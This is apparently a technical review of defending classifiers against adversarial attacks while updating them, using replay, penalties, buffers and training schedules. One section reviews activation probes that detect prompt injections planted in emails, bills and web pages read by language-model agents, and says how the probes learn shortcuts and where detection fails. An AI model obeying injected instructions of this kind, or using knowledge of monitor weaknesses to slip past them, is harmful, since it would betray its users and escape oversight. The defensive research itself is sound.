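None of these updates includes unaltered images in its classification loss, so $w_{\text{clean}}$ is zero and clean accuracy depends on what the network learns from attacked images. The last accuracy column below shows the share of images the network classifies correctly under every attack known at that point. All figures except the hours are percentages.

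| Newest attack | Update | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | All known attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Initial training | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 | 8.68 |
| StAdv | New attack only | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 | 2.78 |
| StAdv | Sampled replay | 84.70 | 57.88 | 54.27 | 14.38 | 51.08 | 48.13 | 2.40 |
| StAdv | Worst-case replay | 83.73 | 57.07 | 58.67 | 12.51 | 49.03 | 51.32 | 4.00 |
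| $\ell_\infty$ | New attack only | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 | 1.57 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sampled replay | 85.05 | 67.30 | 48.07 | 33.38 | 62.52 | 28.96 | 2.27 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Worst-case replay | 83.16 | 65.63 | 56.68 | 36.90 | 65.69 | 35.18 | 5.62 |
| ReColor | New attack only | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 | 3.11 |
| ReColor | Sampled replay | 86.64 | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 2.34 |
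| ReColor | Worst-case replay | 83.64 | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 | 8.45 |

Training on StAdv alone lowered clean accuracy from 91.17% to 80.89% and accuracy against the $\ell_2$ attack from 69.7% to 45.45%. With sampled replay, the figures were 84.7% and 57.88%. Replay recovered about half of the lost $\ell_2$ robustness, with almost no loss of accuracy against StAdv.

Most of the remaining drop probably comes from defending one network against two different attacks, rather than from forgetting. When Dai and colleagues trained networks from scratch on both attacks, accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks was only 58% to 62%, and sampled replay came close to that range.

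Forgetting also depends on how similar the old and new attacks are. Training on the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone brought accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks back to 70.53%, slightly above its starting value, but cut accuracy against StAdv from 54.5% to 11.17%. This is probably because $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks both change pixel values in place, while StAdv moves pixels around. An operator who can replay only a little old data should therefore favour the old attacks that differ most from the new one.

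Clean accuracy rose at each step as the defence against StAdv disappeared. After the last update on the new attack alone, clean accuracy was back at 90.41%, close to the original 91.17%, while accuracy against StAdv was 3.93%. With worst-case replay, the network kept that defence but ended with a clean accuracy of 83.64%. A recovery in clean accuracy after an update can therefore be a sign that the classifier has lost a defence that had been reducing it, and the operator has to test each old attack separately to find out.

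Worst-case replay gave the best protection against all known attacks together, but it takes longer as the number of attacks grows because the defender must generate every attack for each image. Its updates took 4.0, 5.6 and 8.5 hours, while each update with sampled replay took less than 2.5 hours.

### A penalty on logit distance

Dai and colleagues also tried to make the network less sensitive to attacks in general, including those it had not yet seen. They added a penalty for the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of an attacked version:

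$$R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of logits for image $x$, $C(x_i)$ contains the versions of image $x_i$ that the attack may produce, and $m$ is the number of training images. The training loss becomes $L+\lambda R$, with $\lambda$ usually set to 0.5. If an attack changes three logits from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0), the distance is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, so the penalty adds about 1.4 to that image's loss. TRADES has a similar term that compares predicted probabilities instead of logits.

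The penalty comes from a bound on how much worse the network can do under one attack than under another. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be its average losses under two attacks, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger, and let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the greatest distances that the attacks can move the logits of image $x$. Then, with high probability over a sample of $n$ images,

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\ \le\ \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D .$$

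$M_1$ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit, so the difference in loss between two attacked versions of an image is at most $M_1$ times the distance between their logits. That distance is at most the sum of each version's distance from the clean image, which gives $d_1+d_2$. $D$ accounts for the error from measuring the distances on a sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

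A small bound does not guarantee a good classifier, because a network that gives the same logits for every image has distances of zero but is useless. The bound also compares two attacks on one network, while forgetting is a difference between the network before and after an update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover the before-and-after comparison, so only the experiments support using the penalty against forgetting.

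| Newest attack | Update, with penalty | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | All known attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Initial training | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 | 17.17 |
| StAdv | New attack only | 87.24 | 62.22 | 61.50 | 21.40 | 70.87 | 55.04 | 4.24 |
| StAdv | Sampled replay | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 3.47 |
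| $\ell_\infty$ | New attack only | 88.74 | 69.15 | 47.33 | 42.08 | 68.62 | 36.66 | 2.26 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sampled replay | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.68 | 2.87 |
| ReColor | New attack only | 90.45 | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 | 4.24 |
| ReColor | Sampled replay | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 3.35 |

The penalty helped most before any update. A network trained only against the $\ell_2$ attack had 48.23% accuracy against StAdv with the penalty and 2.08% without it, though the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Later updates then had to change the network less. When it trained on StAdv alone, accuracy against the $\ell_2$ attack fell by about 8 points with the penalty, compared with 24 without it.

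But the penalty does not replace replay. After two more updates on new attacks alone, accuracy against StAdv fell to 25.77%, compared with 58.5% when the network also used sampled replay. The penalty also did not clearly beat worst-case replay without a penalty. Worst-case replay ended with slightly higher accuracy against all attacks together (36.02% vs. 34.92%) but lower clean accuracy (83.64% vs. 87.62%). The two sequences took almost the same total time, about 27 hours, because the penalty slowed the initial training. These timings are approximate, since an appendix lists 11 hours instead of 17 for that initial training.

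The kind of penalty matters too. Penalising the network's response to random noise takes less computation than searching for the worst change. When Dai and colleagues used this penalty in initial training, it improved robustness to unseen attacks. During updates, it lowered accuracy against the old and new attacks together for many of the 144 pairs they tried on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. The logit-distance penalty usually raised that accuracy, by up to about 8.7 points, but lowered clean accuracy.

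### Compared with training from scratch

The usual alternative to replay is to train a new network on all known attacks. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues compared their sequence of updates (sampled replay with the penalty) with three ways of training a new network. The hours for the updates include the initial training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Average over four attacks | All four attacks | Hours |
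|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch, worst attack per image | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| Scratch, every attack on each image | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| Scratch, random attack per batch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Updates with replay and penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

The updated network had the highest average accuracy, by more than four points, but the network trained from scratch on the worst attack per image was better against all four attacks together. The penalty may explain part of the difference in the averages, since the networks trained from scratch didn't use it. In total, the updates took twice as long as the fastest training from scratch. Their main advantage is speed once a model is in service, since the last update took 3.35 hours and the fastest new network would have taken 13.

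Training from scratch did better on the other two datasets. On ImageNette, the network trained from scratch on the worst attack for each image classified 55.3% of images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 42.6% for the updated network. Average accuracy across the attacks was 70.9% and 66.2%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, adding the penalty to the updates generally didn't improve results. Dai and colleagues say it is still unclear which approach is better in general.

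The order of the attacks also affected the result on CIFAR-10. When the sequence began with the $\ell_\infty$ attack and ended with the $\ell_2$ attack, worst-case replay without the penalty reached 41.5% against all four attacks, compared with 36.0% in the original order. The 41.5% result also beat all three networks trained from scratch. Although attackers determine the order in which new attacks appear, an operator can choose which known attack to use for the initial training.

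An operator might therefore fix a weakness quickly with an update, then train a new model from scratch. If the new model does much better on old attacks than the updated one, the updates caused forgetting that could have been avoided.

### Which examples to keep in a small buffer

Replay in these experiments draws on the full training set. Operators who can't keep all their data, for storage or privacy reasons, need a smaller buffer.

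| Source of old examples | Cost | What the classifier may forget |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on all data | A full training run for each new attack, and storage for everything | Least, although defences can still conflict |
| Fixed buffer, chosen at random | A short update and little storage | Rare inputs missing from the sample, and older attacks as new ones replace them |
| Fixed buffer, chosen by a rule | The same, plus the cost of scoring candidates | Whatever the rule leaves out |
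| Generated examples | Extra computation at each update, and usually a small buffer | Features that the generated examples fail to reproduce |

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared several choices with a buffer of 2,000 images. The network learned new classes in stages, two at a time on CIFAR-10, as in the experiments of Mi and colleagues. By the last stage, the buffer had room for only 250 images of each old class, while each new class had 5,000.

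Bai and colleagues' basic method keeps images that are close to the average of their class and so represent it well. An alternative adds some images from near the decision boundary, where attacks are most likely to succeed. They also tried generating images by blending stored ones. The ordinary way to blend, called mixup, takes a weighted average of any two images and of their labels. Their own method, TABA, blends an old image with a new one, both of which the network got wrong under attack, and each contributes 45% to 55% of the result. Because the two images come from different classes, the blend is likely to fall near the boundary between those classes.

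| Replay method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD | AutoAttack | Clean, CIFAR-100 | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images near class average | 60.4% | 36.8% | 16.7% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Some boundary images added | 66.5% | 36.9% | 10.9% | 38.1% | 14.2% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary blending | 47.0% | 33.1% | 20.4% | 46.6% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| TABA | 66.0% | 38.4% | 19.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 11.2% |

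On CIFAR-10, adding boundary images to the buffer improved accuracy against PGD but lowered accuracy against the stronger AutoAttack by almost six points. On CIFAR-100, all three measures fell. These results are consistent with Mi and colleagues' rule of keeping images close to the boundary out of the buffer. TABA did better, gaining about 1.2 to 3 points of robust accuracy over the basic method, although it lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

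TABA was more robust against PGD than ordinary blending mostly because it restricts the blending proportions to a narrow range. Without that restriction, blending old and new boundary images gave 32.2% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10, less than ordinary blending. TABA also needs a buffer of stored images, unlike methods that recreate old examples without storing any. For malware or email, a blend of two examples may be meaningless, so TABA's results may not carry over.

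Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, choose a spread of easy and difficult examples instead. Their method, SSEAT, trains a network on clean images and then on one new attack per stage. To score an image for replay, it makes $A$ altered copies, for example by changing the colours or covering part of the picture, and counts how many copies the network assigns to each class. With $Q_c$ as the count for class $c$, the image's uncertainty is

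$$r(x)=1-\frac{1}{A}\max_c Q_c .$$

If the network labels nine of an image's ten copies "cat", the image's uncertainty is 0.1. If the most common label covers only five copies, the uncertainty is 0.5. SSEAT sorts the candidate images by uncertainty and takes images at regular intervals along the list, so the buffer contains both typical images and ones near the decision boundary.

The buffer holds 1,000 images, and each attack adds 1,000 candidates. After each stage, SSEAT forms the next buffer by keeping every second image from the combined list of old buffer images and new attacked images. If images from all stages are spread evenly along the list, each later stage halves the number left from earlier ones. The first attack would then have 500 images in the buffer after its own stage, 250 after the next and about 31 after the fifth. A fixed, equal quota would prevent this, keeping about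 167 images for each of five attacks and a clean group.

SSEAT had the highest accuracy on attacked images in nearly every test, with little or no loss of clean accuracy compared with competing methods. However, its results on clean images don't support Wang and colleagues' claim of better classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SSEAT's clean accuracy was 81.92%, compared with 83.01% for ordinary adversarial training with PGD and 83.22% for LBGAT, another competitor. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 63.37%, 64.11% and 64.56%. In a further CIFAR-10 comparison with different attacks, SSEAT reached 83.14%, still just below LBGAT.

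The improvement over training on a series of attacks without replay was much larger. That baseline's clean accuracy was 60.52%, about 21 points below SSEAT's. However, SSEAT also includes a term that keeps the new model's predictions close to the previous model's. In a separate set of tests, that term alone gave 80.22%, replay alone 81.97%, and both together 82.92%, so either one recovers most of the loss. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their selection rule with a random buffer of the same size, so their tests support replay but not this way of choosing examples.

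The robustness figures may also be unreliable. The attackers in these tests had no access to the network, so their attacks were weaker than those in Dai and colleagues' experiments. In one test with 1,000 attacked training images per stage, the network correctly classified about 92% of attacked images but only 78.8% of clean ones. Attacks normally make images harder to classify, so the network may have learned to recognize traces that these attacks leave. With 100 attacked images per stage, it correctly classified 81.5% of clean images.

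### How large should the clean share be?

I found few experiments that vary only the share of clean data in an adversarial update. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) ran the most direct of these, in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, on models that find the answer to a question in a passage, not on classifiers. The attack adds a misleading sentence to the passage. They fine-tuned a small language model with 14 million weights on five mixes of clean and attacked passages, then measured how often its answer exactly matched the correct one.

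| Clean share of training data | Correct on attacked passages | Correct on clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.0% | 78.2% |
| 90% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| 80% | 66.6% | 62.9% |
| 70% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| 60% | 47.0% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 45.6% | 44.9% |

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh call 80% clean data the best mix, but clean accuracy fell by about 15 points even with 80% or 90% clean data. Adding more attacks to the mix made the model worse on attacked passages too, so the mix does not simply trade clean accuracy for robustness. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that the model was too small, but the amount of data may also be a reason. If every mix used the same 1,779 attacked passages, the 90% mix had about 16,000 clean passages and the 50% mix had fewer than 1,800, so the experiment changed the amount of training data as well as the proportions.

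With 80% clean data, the accuracy of a model about eight times as large rose from 68.9% to 88.4% on attacked passages and from 85.5% to 90.0% on clean ones. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that 80% is best for both sizes, but they tested the larger model only at that share. The result is better evidence that the right mix depends on the model than that 80% is a good general rule.

Work on removing backdoors offers indirect evidence about how much clean data an update needs. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), cutting the clean data from 5% to 1.25% raised the median attack success rate from 16.3% to 26.9% on one image dataset and from 3.7% to 10.8% on another, and results varied more between tests. For malware classifiers, *PBP* (2024) found that accuracy on clean inputs barely depended on how much of the fine-tuning data came from the original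 training set. This suggests that an operator who has lost the old data can use new clean examples, at least for this kind of backdoor removal.

An operator can train classifiers on several mixes and compare them on old attacks, new attacks and recent benign inputs. Each run should use the same number of training steps, because otherwise a better result may come from longer training.

### Which benign examples matter?

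A large random sample of benign traffic may contain very few inputs that resemble an attack. The detector can then learn to flag a harmless feature that happens to be common in the attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed how this happens and how a small number of well-chosen examples can correct it.

Kale and Vishwanath studied probes, which are small classifiers that run on a language model's internal activations. The probes are meant to detect injected instructions when a model acting as an agent reads emails, files or web pages. They serve as a first filter that takes little compute, and anything they flag goes to a slower second check. For each of six models, Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs in AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking.

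Probes usually learn only from attacked runs, with the moments just after the agent reads an injection as positive examples and all other moments as negative ones. But injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. A simple classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the conversation step and text length, ranked an attack above a negative example 91% to 98% of the time. A probe can therefore get an excellent score without recognizing injections.

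Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. If the attack is in a bill the agent opens, the twin contains the original bill. A look-alike contains a harmless notice about a meeting in the attack's format, such as a block of text marked as important and signed with the user's name. They also added other moments from runs without attacks. As further positive examples, they added attackers' requests without any special format.

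In applications from the probes' training data, a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes at the default threshold of 0.5. With the new training data and a slightly different classifier, these rates fell to 17% and 11%. To find out which examples were responsible for the drop, Kale and Vishwanath added each kind separately and kept the classifier the same. The table gives medians over the six models. The last two columns are for new applications, where a high figure is good. "Plain attacks" are attackers' requests without the special format, and "successful attacks" are those that the agent obeyed.

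| Training data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain attacks flagged, new applications | Successful attacks flagged, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| With clean moments from other points | 45% | 94% | 83% | 86% |
| With twins | 22% | 89% | 76% | 91% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 60% | 74% |
| With twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 56% | 78% |
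| With all additions | 17% | 11% | 58% | 82% |

Twins stopped the probe from relying on position in the conversation, and look-alikes stopped it from relying on format, but neither fixed the other problem well. The same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than twins, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more benign data. The additions were also small. Kale and Vishwanath added only 445 to 584 look-alikes to each model's training set, which had between about 12,000 and 19,000 standard negative examples.

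The fix did not fully carry over to other formats. When harmless notices were put into two attack formats for which the training data had no look-alikes, such as a line beginning with "TODO:", the probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. That was down from 92%, but far above the 11% for the format it had trained on. An operator who retrains on a new family of attacks would therefore need harmless look-alikes for that family. The limited transfer between formats may also explain why, in *PIDS-Bench*, adding benign prompts reduced false alarms on similar prompts but not on prompts from elsewhere.

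In new applications, the additions lowered detection of some attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged 95% of plain attacks, while the probe with all the additions flagged only 58%. Look-alikes account for most of this loss, as the table shows. Training the probe on these harmless texts in an attack's format seems to have lowered its scores for unfamiliar attacks as well.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, the new probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications and the standard probe caught 80%. When they set it using the new application's own normal traffic, the new probe caught 74% and the standard one 87%. With the threshold from the training applications, the new probe was clearly better than the standard one for two of the six models and clearly worse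 for two.

A stricter threshold also removes many false alarms without any new data. If attacks make up 1% of traffic in familiar applications, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million items to the second check at the default threshold, and the new probe would send about 74,000. With a threshold set on normal traffic in those applications, both would send about 20,000. Even then, the standard probe flagged 22% of harmless look-alikes and the new one flagged 2%. The extra examples are therefore most useful where harmless text often resembles an attack.

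All this evidence comes from one simulated environment, and none of the attackers tried to evade the probes. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker's bank account or email address within an application, so the probes may have recognized those details in familiar applications. Kale and Vishwanath trained each probe from scratch on a larger set rather than updating an old one, so the study shows which benign examples are useful but not how well they prevent forgetting.

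Difficult benign examples can reduce detection in malware classifiers too. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compared the effects of adding adversarially altered benign files and adversarially altered malware to a detector's training data. At the same false-positive rates, the benign files lowered detection by 0.96 to 2.19 percentage points more than the malware did. The experiment tested poisoning, so it doesn't show how carefully checked benign files that resemble malware would affect detection. But an operator who adds such files should measure detection as well as false alarms.

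## How should the learning rate and attack strength be set?

Even with a good mix of data, an update can damage a classifier if it changes the weights too much at once. The operator can limit the size of each change by lowering the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient. An operator who generates attacks during training can also choose their strength. Starting with a low learning rate and weak attacks usually protects clean accuracy, but if the classifier already resists attacks, a period of training on weak ones can reduce that resistance.

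### Why a large early step does damage

Each training step on new attacks changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the new attacks. For a small step, the loss on old data changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} .$$

Here $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient of the loss on old data, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and summing. A step on the new attacks lowers both losses if the product is positive, but raises the loss on old data if it is negative. Suppose a network has two weights, with $g_{\text{old}}=(0.3,-0.1)$ and $g_{\text{new}}=(-2,1)$. The product is −0.7, so a step raises the old loss by 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.1 and by 0.0007 at a rate of 0.001. The first steps tend to be the largest,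 because the classifier still gets the new attacks wrong, which makes their gradients large.

A classifier that has finished training on the old data has a $g_{\text{old}}$ close to zero, so this formula, which leaves out curvature, predicts almost no damage. Curvature is how sharply the old loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. If the curvature along the step is $h$, the old loss rises by a further $\tfrac12 h\,\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert^2$. With $h=10$ and a gradient of length 2, this adds 0.2 to the old loss at a learning rate of 0.1 but only 0.002 at 0.01.

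Replay gives little protection on the first step. Including old data in the update with weight $w_{\text{old}}$ adds $-\eta\, w_{\text{old}}\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ to the change in the old loss. This term always helps, but it is tiny while $g_{\text{old}}$ is near zero. Replay corrects the weights only after they have moved, and small steps let that correction begin before the damage is large. Without replay, a low learning rate mostly delays the damage, since ten steps at 0.01 in the same direction raise the old loss by the same 0.2 as one step at 0.1.

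### The "slow start, fast decay" schedule

In 2020, Jeddi and colleagues proposed a short fine-tuning phase after normal training. In their CIFAR experiments, it lasted 10 epochs (passes through the data), following 200 epochs of normal training. The learning rate starts low so that the network doesn't lose what it learned from clean images, rises smoothly over the first few epochs, and then falls quickly so that the network has little time to overfit.

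The learning-rate experiments support the fast decay more than the slow start. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained network with six schedules that each halved the learning rate every $i$ epochs. With a larger $i$, and so a slower decay, the network became more robust on its training images but less accurate on test images, both clean and attacked. Only $i$ differed between the schedules, so the comparison doesn't show whether the slow start helped.

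The table gives their main results, with robust accuracy measured against 20-step PGD. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Free, Fast, YOPO and ATTA are versions of adversarial training that need less computation.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
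|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.1% |
| PGD from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 68.0% | 45.0% |
| Free | 86.0% | 46.8% | 64.5% | 43.5% |
| Fast | 83.8% | 46.1% | 61.0% | 43.5% |
| YOPO | 86.7% | 48.0% | not given | not given |
| ATTA | 85.7% | 51.0% | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.2% | 51.7% | 69.5% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuning, more pretraining data | 88.4% | 52.8% | 74.5% | 50.5% |

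On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning beat every alternative on both clean and robust accuracy, although several alternatives used a different network design. On ImageNet, without extra pretraining data, it had the highest clean accuracy of the robust methods but the lowest robust accuracy. More pretraining data helped a lot on ImageNet, even though the fine-tuning used only the original images.

Other work casts doubt on the claim that fine-tuning gives better results than full adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, had already trained a network of the same design with ordinary PGD training and kept the best checkpoint. It reached 57.7% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, six points more than the fine-tuned network, with clean accuracy about two points lower. The two results come from separate experiments, and choosing the checkpoint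 on test images slightly inflates its measured accuracy. Even so, much of the advantage Jeddi and colleagues found probably came from comparing their method with networks that had trained for too long.

Two other studies also found smaller benefits. In *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023), adversarial fine-tuning alone gave about the same clean accuracy as ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy improved by two to three points only when constraints on the network's internal representations were added. In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020), fine-tuning a normally trained CIFAR-10 network for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001 gave robust accuracy slightly above the 51.7% in the table, but about five points below what the same method achieved with full training.

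Fine-tuning saves the most time when the operator already has a trained model. On CIFAR-100, it took 486 minutes, about a tenth of the roughly 5,000 minutes needed for full PGD training of the same network. An operator starting from nothing would also need about 750 minutes of normal training, which reduces the speedup from about ten times to about four.

### Raising the attack strength gradually

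Full-strength attacks from the first training step can stop a network from learning its task at all. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six normally pretrained networks on five image datasets, including ones of aircraft models and dog breeds. They used a PGD attack with an adaptive step size.

In normal fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rose from the first epoch. With attacks fixed at 4/255, it stayed near zero until about epoch 10 on a set of varied objects (Caltech), until about epoch 25 on car models, and until after epoch 30 on aircraft. The runs lasted only 50 epochs. Networks that started learning later also lost more clean accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9 between the delay and the drop. This doesn't prove that the delay caused the drop, since a harder task could cause both.

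The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to raise the strength over time. At epoch $t$, the attack can change each pixel value by $\varepsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where $\varepsilon_g$ is the target strength and

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2 .\end{cases}$$

With $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. The attacks then increase to about half strength by epoch 24 and are at full strength from epoch 37. The table shows the results for SWIN, a widely used image model, at a target of 4/255. The "expected" columns are explained below.

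| Images | Clean, fixed | Clean, gradual | Robust, fixed | Robust, gradual | Expected, fixed | Expected, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.70% | 73.80% | 4.80% | 32.00% | 6.11% | 53.75% |
| Caltech | 79.97% | 85.43% | 57.16% | 56.39% | 69.19% | 72.04% |
| Cars | 60.20% | 84.70% | 29.70% | 43.20% | 44.74% | 66.41% |
| Birds | 72.25% | 82.29% | 41.87% | 41.61% | 57.55% | 63.82% |
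| Dogs | 61.89% | 72.70% | 26.89% | 24.32% | 44.17% | 48.50% |

On Aircraft, the gradual schedule turned a useless classifier into a working one. On Dogs, it raised clean accuracy by almost 11 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.6. Ngnawé and colleagues chose $T_1$ and $T_2$ partly from SWIN's behaviour on Aircraft, so the Aircraft result may somewhat overstate the schedule's benefit. However, compared with fixed attacks, the same settings raised clean accuracy for all 30 combinations of network and dataset, while lowering robust accuracy in 9 of them at 4/255 and in 2 at 8/255.

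The gradient formula offers a possible explanation. Clean and attacked images can have gradients that point in opposite directions, and this seems to happen when a network starts without any robustness. In the experiments, normal fine-tuning lowered the loss on clean images but raised it on attacked ones. Training with fixed attacks lowered neither loss much during the first 20 epochs. With the gradual schedule, the network first reached a low clean loss, then lowered the attacked loss with little increase in the clean one.

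Attack strength has to increase gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from clean images to full strength, accuracy collapsed and didn't recover, unless the switch came early. Choosing a strength at random for each epoch also failed on the harder datasets, because the model faced strong attacks too soon. A steady increase over the whole run worked almost as well as the full schedule. So did an automatic version, which waits until validation accuracy levels off before starting the increase. On Aircraft, the automatic version gave SWIN 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, close to the figures in the table.

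Increasing attack strength gradually seems to matter less when training from scratch, though this depends on the type of network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that increasing it over 20 epochs improved clean and robust accuracy for vision transformers, the family that includes SWIN. Earlier work had found little benefit for ResNets, an older design. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) describes starting on clean images and switching to attacks partway through. On a shortened schedule, this worked about as well as using attacks throughout.

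Starting with clean images is riskier for a classifier that already has defences. When Ngnawé and colleagues repeated their tests with robustly pretrained networks, the gradual schedule raised a robust SWIN's clean accuracy on Aircraft at 4/255 from 74.0% to 77.2% but lowered its robust accuracy from 56.5% to 49.9%. This is probably because the network loses some robustness during the clean epochs, as in Zhou and Hua's experiment, where training on clean images alone undid much of a PGD defence. An operator could keep replaying old attacks at full strength and gradually raise only the strength of new ones, but these experiments don't test that combination.

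The final attack strength also involves a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned networks with attacks of either 8/255 or 10/255, then tested them against attacks of 8/255. The stronger training attacks raised robust accuracy from 23.3% to 25.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.2% to 66.6%.

Attacks on text and software have no pixel limit to raise, but an operator could limit how many words an attack may replace or how many changes it may make to a file, then raise that limit during the update. The image results suggest this is worth trying, but they don't show that it works.

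### Expected robustness

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy describe two extremes, in which the attacker does nothing or uses the full permitted strength. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all strengths in between:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon .$$

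$\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon$ is accuracy under attacks of strength $\varepsilon$, so expected robustness is the area under the accuracy curve divided by the range of strengths. In practice, one tests a few strengths and joins the points with straight lines. If accuracy is 80% on clean images, 60% at half strength and 30% at full strength, it averages 70% over the first half of the range and 45% over the second, which gives an expected robustness of 57.5%.

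The gradual schedule had higher expected robustness in every test with normally pretrained networks. But this measure is calculated as if weak attacks were as common as strong ones, and an attacker trying to get past a filter has little reason to use a weak attack. On Dogs, it also almost exactly equals the average of clean and robust accuracy, so the higher score mostly reflects the 11-point gain in clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that operators should choose a distribution of attack strengths that fits their situation.

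Suppose a share $q$ of inputs carries full-strength attacks and the rest are clean. On Dogs, the gradual schedule gives 10.81 more correct answers per 100 clean inputs than fixed attacks do, and 2.57 fewer per 100 attacked inputs. It therefore makes fewer errors as long as $10.81(1-q)>2.57q$, which holds until about 81% of inputs are attacked. But if an error on an attacked input is 100 times as bad as one on a clean input, fixed attacks become the better choice once about 4% of inputs are attacked.

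### Updating only part of the network

Many image classifiers consist of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, which assigns a class from those features. Operators often take a pretrained encoder and add a new head. The head's weights start out random, so they have to change a lot, while the encoder's weights are already useful. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, tried different learning rates for the two parts:

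| Encoder rate | Head rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 77.8% | 75.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 45.6% | 42.0% |

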